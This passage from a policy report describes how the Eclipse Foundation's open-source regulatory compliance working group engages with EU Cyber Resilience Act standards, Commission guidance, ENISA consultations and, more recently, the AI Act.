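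Neag would rather have manufacturers use information that software can generate and check automatically, such as component lists, build records and notices about known vulnerabilities. OpenSSF's *Aligning on Machine-Readable Signals as the Foundation for Due Diligence* (2026) extends the idea to signals about maintenance activity and responsiveness to security reports. This approach keeps the evidence current, and nobody has to sign anything. But it provides no money for the maintainers, and automated data will rarely show whether a lone maintainer has a successor in mind.

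The two camps are closer than they appear. Neag accepts public attestations that anyone can verify and that relate to a particular software file. In October 2026 OpenSSF (2026) promoted its Gemara project as a way to simplify security attestations and help with CRA due diligence. The camps mainly disagree about whether a person or organisation should vouch for a project, and whether anyone should pay them for it.

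The abstract of another FOSDEM talk, *Can security attestations deliver on their promise to simplify due diligence*, makes the opposite criticism, that current proposals are too lightweight to help manufacturers or maintainers much. It also cites data from the JavaScript and Rust languages, where hundreds of thousands of widely used packages have no steward, so a scheme that relied on foundations would miss nearly all of them.

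### Overlap with OpenSSF, OpenChain and OCCTET

The Linux Foundation's projects have written their own guidance, some of which duplicates the group's. The OpenSSF's *Stewards Playbook* and the stewards white paper both explain Article 24. According to the Linux Foundation's *How OSPOs Are Preparing Organizations for the EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the playbook helps a steward identify its projects, security contacts and reporting process. The white paper is better on doubtful cases and open questions. A new steward would probably want both, although a single document could have covered the same material.

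Maintainers already have a usable security baseline from OpenSSF, which is further ahead here than the specification process that the seven foundations set up at Eclipse. OpenSSF's *CRA Readiness Guide for Maintainers and Developers* has a checklist of eight voluntary steps, including a published vulnerability policy, multi-factor authentication and release notes that list security fixes. The last step is to reach level 1 of OpenSSF's Open Source Project Security Baseline, which most projects will nearly have done if they have completed the other seven.

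The advice on attestations is nearly contradictory. OpenSSF tells maintainers to avoid giving "formal compliance assurances", while the working group wants to make attestations worthwhile for them. A maintainer could follow OpenSSF's advice and still provide an attestation only if it described the project's practices without guaranteeing that they met the law, but Article 25 is about assessing conformity with the law's requirements.

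OpenChain is a Linux Foundation project on compliance in software supply chains. Its *CRA Checklist RC1*, a release candidate, covers importers and distributors as well as manufacturers and stewards. The checklist complements the working group's papers, which concentrate on manufacturers and stewards.

Eclipse's OCCTET toolkit, by contrast, is software. The EU funds the project, which is separate from the working group and aimed at small and medium-sized companies. *Eclipse Foundation Releases Free Toolkit to Help SMEs Prepare* (Loungou, 2026) announced the toolkit on 10 September 2026, the day before manufacturers' reporting duties began. The tools help a company identify the components in its software, deal with vulnerabilities and prepare compliance documents. A small router company, for example, needs a tool to find the library in its product as well as a white paper that explains due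 diligence.

It is unclear whether all this guidance reaches the people it is for. *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* (Muncaster, 2026) reported an OpenSSF figure of 66% in June. The headline describes these people as unaware of the Act, but the article's summary describes them as "unready and unaware" of the compliance deadline, and someone can know the law without knowing the date. The figure also depends on whom OpenSSF asked, since a volunteer with no duties under the CRA has much less reason to know about it than a manufacturer's security team. It suggests a large unmet need for basic guidance, but without a comparable earlier figure it can't show whether the working group has made any difference.

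## How the group takes part in European standards and rule-making

The group's own documents can only explain the rules, so to change them it has to reach the people who draft European standards and guidance. In April 2024 the Eclipse Foundation and its co-signatories blamed open-source communities' lack of access to this work partly on the standards bodies' governance, but also admitted that the communities had little experience of formal standardisation and few resources for it.

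The working group tries to solve both problems. Eclipse gets access as a single organisation, and its staff track drafts and deadlines for projects that have no one available to do it. The workload is still heavy. By November 2025 so many consultations were open that Rico started a public list of them on GitHub, which the Eclipse Foundation announced in *Community feedback for CRA PT1 and PT4 via NSBs*.

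### What each route allows

The members of CEN and CENELEC are national bodies, such as Germany's DIN. As a liaison organisation, Eclipse can read and comment on working drafts but cannot vote. ETSI lets companies and associations join directly and help write drafts, but under EU rules only national standards bodies have the final vote on standards requested by the Commission.

The Eclipse Foundation also has a seat on the CRA Expert Group, which advises the Commission on applying the law. Members can comment on some guidance before the public sees it, whereas anyone can respond to a public consultation.

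| Route | What Eclipse can read | Can it comment? | Who decides on the text | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEN and CENELEC liaison | Working drafts | Yes | National standards bodies | Working drafts |
| ETSI | Committee drafts | Yes | National standards bodies | Internal committee papers |
| CRA Expert Group | Early drafts of guidance | Yes | The Commission | The drafts and comments on them |
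| Public consultation | Published drafts | Yes, like anyone else | The body that consults | Usually nothing |

Confidentiality is a particular problem for a group that does most of its drafting in public. Eclipse can take a maintainer's concern to the Expert Group, but the maintainer can't see the draft or check what Eclipse said about it.

The Expert Group first met in February 2025. According to Rico (2025) in *ORC Monthly*, members from open-source foundations and the IT industry called due diligence a critical area for guidance and also asked for guidance on components. The working group illustrated maintainers' worries at the meeting with a question from its FAQ about what the law means for someone who "monetises" an open-source project.

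Individual developers can also comment on standards through their country's national standards body. In November 2025, members discussed on the ORC Working Group's mailing list whether to send comments this way on the drafts of two CEN-CENELEC project teams, PT1 and PT4. In the same thread, a member pointed to ETSI's consultation on its draft product standards and to notes based on Jordan Maris's work. Commenting through a national body doesn't require Eclipse membership, but the developer has to read a long technical draft and find out how the body collects comments.

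### From the Commission's request to an official citation

The Commission published its standardisation request, with three milestones, on 3 February 2025. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, had already responded to the 2024 draft. In *CRA standards request draft published*, it welcomed the first explicit reference to open source in a European standards request.

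After a request, a committee of experts writes a draft and sends it out for public enquiry. National bodies collect comments, the committee revises the text, and the national bodies vote on it. If they approve the standard, CEN and CENELEC, or ETSI, publish it. The Commission then decides whether to cite the standard in the Official Journal, and only a cited standard gives a manufacturer the presumption of conformity.

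The first two standards to pass the formal vote are "horizontal", meaning that they apply to all kinds of product. EN 40000-1-1 defines the vocabulary, and EN 40000-1-2 sets out principles for managing a product's security from design to decommissioning. The enquiry on EN 40000-1-2 began on 9 October 2025, according to CEN/CENELEC's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025), a catalogue entry for the draft. IBF Solutions (2026), a machine-safety consultancy, reported that both standards had passed the formal vote by early October 2026.

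The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* gives 18 November 2026 as the standard's publication date, about 11 weeks after the 30 August deadline that the standardisation request had set for the first horizontal standards. The announcement mentions more than 30 standards in development but does not mention a citation in the Official Journal.

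| Standard | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| EN 40000-1-1 (vocabulary) and EN 40000-1-2 (principles) | Approved in October 2026, published in November |
| prEN 40000-1-3 (vulnerability handling) | Draft in August 2026 |
| 17 ETSI product standards | Final drafts in August 2026, final versions expected by December |

The router company mainly needs one of the 17 ETSI standards, which cover product types such as routers, browsers and password managers. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reports that ETSI released the final drafts on 13 August 2026 and sent them to 41 member organisations. Comments were due between mid-September and mid-November, depending on the product. Several drafts require a software bill of materials, so the company would have to list the volunteers' library among its router's components.

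If ETSI keeps to this timetable and the Commission cites the router standard quickly, the company will have most of 2027 to apply it. Otherwise, it may have to book an outside assessor without knowing whether it will need one.

The most important draft for open-source maintainers is probably the one on vulnerability handling. The "pr" in its number marks it as a draft, and it was still a draft when *CRA-Normen werden konkret* (Roith, 2026) explained to manufacturers how to prepare for it.

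### Six contributions in early 2025

The group commented on this standard early. In the first half of 2025 it made six formal contributions to standards and policy, which its co-chairs described that August for the Eclipse Foundation (2025):

- **Vulnerability handling standard:** comments on clause 4.4, about coordinated disclosure, asked for flexibility and transparency because projects and their maintainers' capacities vary so much.
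- **PT1 standard:** detailed comments asked CEN and CENELEC for clearer language, so that the text would not accidentally shut open-source practices out of the ways to comply.
- **Important and critical products:** feedback on the Commission's draft descriptions of these categories asked for clear definitions that took account of open-source components.
- **Open-source hardware:** comments on draft EU guidance asked for an inclusive and transparent process.
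- **Cybersecurity Act:** a response to the consultation on revising this separate EU law covered the possible effects on how people develop and maintain open-source software.
- **Open-source guidance:** further comments went to the Commission on a draft that only the Expert Group could see.

Clause 4.4 illustrates why the group spends time on standards that don't bind its volunteers. Suppose the standard required a manufacturer to agree a disclosure date with the developer of every affected component within five days. A commercial supplier could manage that, but the library's volunteers might be on holiday, and the router company would then have to break the standard or replace the library. A flexible clause could let the company record that it had tried to reach them and then fix its own product.

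It is much harder to tell whether the comments had any effect, because the co-chairs listed the group's requests without saying which ones the drafters accepted. The vulnerability standard was also still a draft a year later, so its wording could change again.

The group had no finished specification of its own, so it could only comment on texts that others had written. In 2024 the foundations had hoped for a larger role, but comments can still matter because a single sentence in a harmonised standard can affect thousands of manufacturers.

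### The Commission's guidance, from draft to final text

On 3 March 2026 the Commission published its draft guidance on the CRA. The draft had a section on free and open-source software, and the group treated it as a priority. The same day, Rico told the mailing list in *Draft CRA Commission guidance published for feedback* that the Expert Group would discuss the draft on 4 March. The group's representatives could therefore ask the Commission to clarify passages before members wrote their comments.

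Members discussed the draft CRA guidance at a public meeting, then commented in a shared document and used a GitHub thread to work out the replies. In *Comments to the CRA Guidance draft*, Rico planned to close the group's text on 27 March, four days before the Commission's deadline, so that members could reuse it in their own submissions. The Commission then extended the deadline to 13 April. After a last meeting to settle open points, Rico announced the final version on 9 April in *CRA Guidance Package Feedback*, encouraged members to copy from it, and mentioned a few more proposals on GitHub that the group had left out.

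One proposal discussed there came from CPANSec, the Perl security group, which wanted to reorder the questions in the draft's flowchart for deciding who is a steward. If an organisation was not responsible for publishing the software, the next question would be whether it systematically supported that software. CPANSec hoped this would let a community set up a separate organisation, perhaps a cooperative owned by the maintainers, to carry out the steward's duties. That could help communities such as Perl's, whose existing foundation has little to do with their infrastructure. CPANSec made the proposal in its own comments to the Commission and cited a diagram from the working group's GitHub, but this doesn't make it the working group's position.

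Other open-source organisations made their own submissions to the Commission. The French consultancy Inno³ filed a joint contribution with CNLL, which represents French open-source companies, and describes it in *Contributing to the European Commission’s upcoming CRA guidance*. The Commission may take a point more seriously if several organisations make it, but outsiders will find it harder to tell which of them persuaded the Commission.

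The European Commission published the final guidance on 27 July, with 67 practical examples. Its announcement, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, credits the Expert Group and the public consultation without naming any contributor. The guidance covers several subjects that the working group cared about, including when open-source software falls within the law. But Article 26 of the CRA already required the Commission to cover that question, so its inclusion is not evidence that the group's lobbying succeeded.

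The Center for Cybersecurity Policy links changes between the draft and the final text to comments from the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry body. These changes clarify the law's scope, give manufacturers more flexibility on product support and reduce the risk that routine security fixes trigger disproportionate compliance work. The coalition has an interest in claiming credit, and others may have asked for the same changes. There is no comparable account of which of the working group's requests the Commission accepted or refused.

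The draft's influence on the group is easier to trace than the reverse. Version 2.0 of the group's stewards white paper adopted the draft's categories of sustained support and its treatment of non-profit organisations. Rico also listed a new section on when an organisation "becomes aware" of a vulnerability, which starts the 24-hour reporting deadline.

Under the final guidance, a company becomes aware of an exploited flaw when its initial assessment reaches a reasonable degree of certainty, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law. If a researcher emails a router company about a flaw on Monday and its engineers confirm on Wednesday that attackers are exploiting it, the 24-hour reporting period would normally start on Wednesday. The company should keep a record of that assessment, because ENISA's reporting platform opened in September without a field for the time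 of awareness in such cases.

### Working with ENISA

ENISA writes technical advice that is more detailed than the Commission's guidance. In October 2026 it opened a consultation on policies for coordinated disclosure, security advisories for users about flaws, and security.txt, a small file on a website that lists where researchers can report them. Comments were due on 15 November, and Giacomoni (2026) asked members in *ORC Monthly* to help write the group's response on GitHub.

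ENISA's draft is useful to the group, whose own unfinished specification covers many of the same topics. For example, a project without its own website may need somewhere else to publish its security contact, and ENISA can easily allow for that before the text is final.

The group seems to have become involved later in the work on software bills of materials. ENISA published its technical advisory on 22 October, and the cyber resilience SIG then began reviewing it. Giacomoni's update doesn't mention any earlier contribution by the group. The review may still help manufacturers decide what to ask projects for, but the group will have to wait for a revision to change ENISA's advice.

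### The move into AI

The group's charter mentions AI, but its early work was mostly about cybersecurity. On 25 March 2026, Dave Russo of Red Hat started a mailing-list discussion of the EU's AI Act. On 17 April, the Eclipse Foundation's *Action required* proposed an AI Policy and Compliance SIG with Russo as lead.

Apart from Rico, 30 people replied to the proposal between 26 and 30 April, according to the list index of the Eclipse Foundation (2026). That is more than three times as many as answered the call to support the statement on attestations. The Steering Committee approved the proposal in May, and the SIG first met on 29 June. Its own mailing list had 44 subscribers by September.

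The group's first response on the AI Act began before the SIG existed. On 8 May the Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines for Article 50, which contains four transparency duties. Providers must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content and tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. Organisations that use AI systems must disclose deepfakes and certain AI-generated texts, and tell people when a system analyses their emotions or sorts them by biometric traits. McCann FitzGerald's *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on Transparency Obligations* explains that these duties apply whether or not a system counts as high-risk. They matter to open-source developers because the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover Article 50.

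On 20 May, Ciarán O'Riordan, Eclipse's director of European policy, asked for comments in the Eclipse Foundation's *ORC response to EC Consultation on draft AI Act transparency guidelines*. The first contributions were due four days later, which left no time for a dedicated call. On 26 May he circulated a consolidated draft and thanked two people for written input and others for comments made during calls. The Steering Committee then had to approve the final text before the consultation closed on 3 June. The ORC Working Group later confirmed that it had submitted a response.

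The Eclipse Foundation's *ORC response to EC Consultation on draft AI Act high-risk AI guidelines* also set out a timetable for a group response, this time on high-risk AI, the permitted uses that the AI Act regulates most strictly. The consultation closed on 23 July. But a later SIG meeting summary in the ORC Working Group's archive mentions comments submitted by the Eclipse Foundation instead. Eclipse had also given informal feedback on cybersecurity standards for the AI Act. Members may well have contributed to both, but a submission from Eclipse doesn't carry the same weight as one agreed by the group's members.

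The SIG's first deliverable was feedback to ENISA on the secure use of AI in software development. This is closer to the group's older work than the Article 50 response is, because a router company has to meet the CRA's security requirements for the whole product even if a developer used an AI system to write part of its software.

The two laws also overlap directly. Under Article 12 of the CRA, a high-risk AI product that meets the CRA's essential requirements can also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that its EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection the AI Act requires. A company could therefore do some of the security work once for both laws. A community contributor has mapped the overlapping requirements, and the group invited members of both SIGs in its autumn update to discuss the mapping on GitHub. The group has not adopted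 it as a joint position.

Much of the rest is still being planned. In autumn 2026 the SIG was considering an inventory, a set of answers to common questions about the AI Act and a white paper on how AI relates to the CRA, but its plan for these documents was still a draft. It had also scheduled calls to discuss whether to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models and how to meet the CRA's security review requirements for code written by AI agents.
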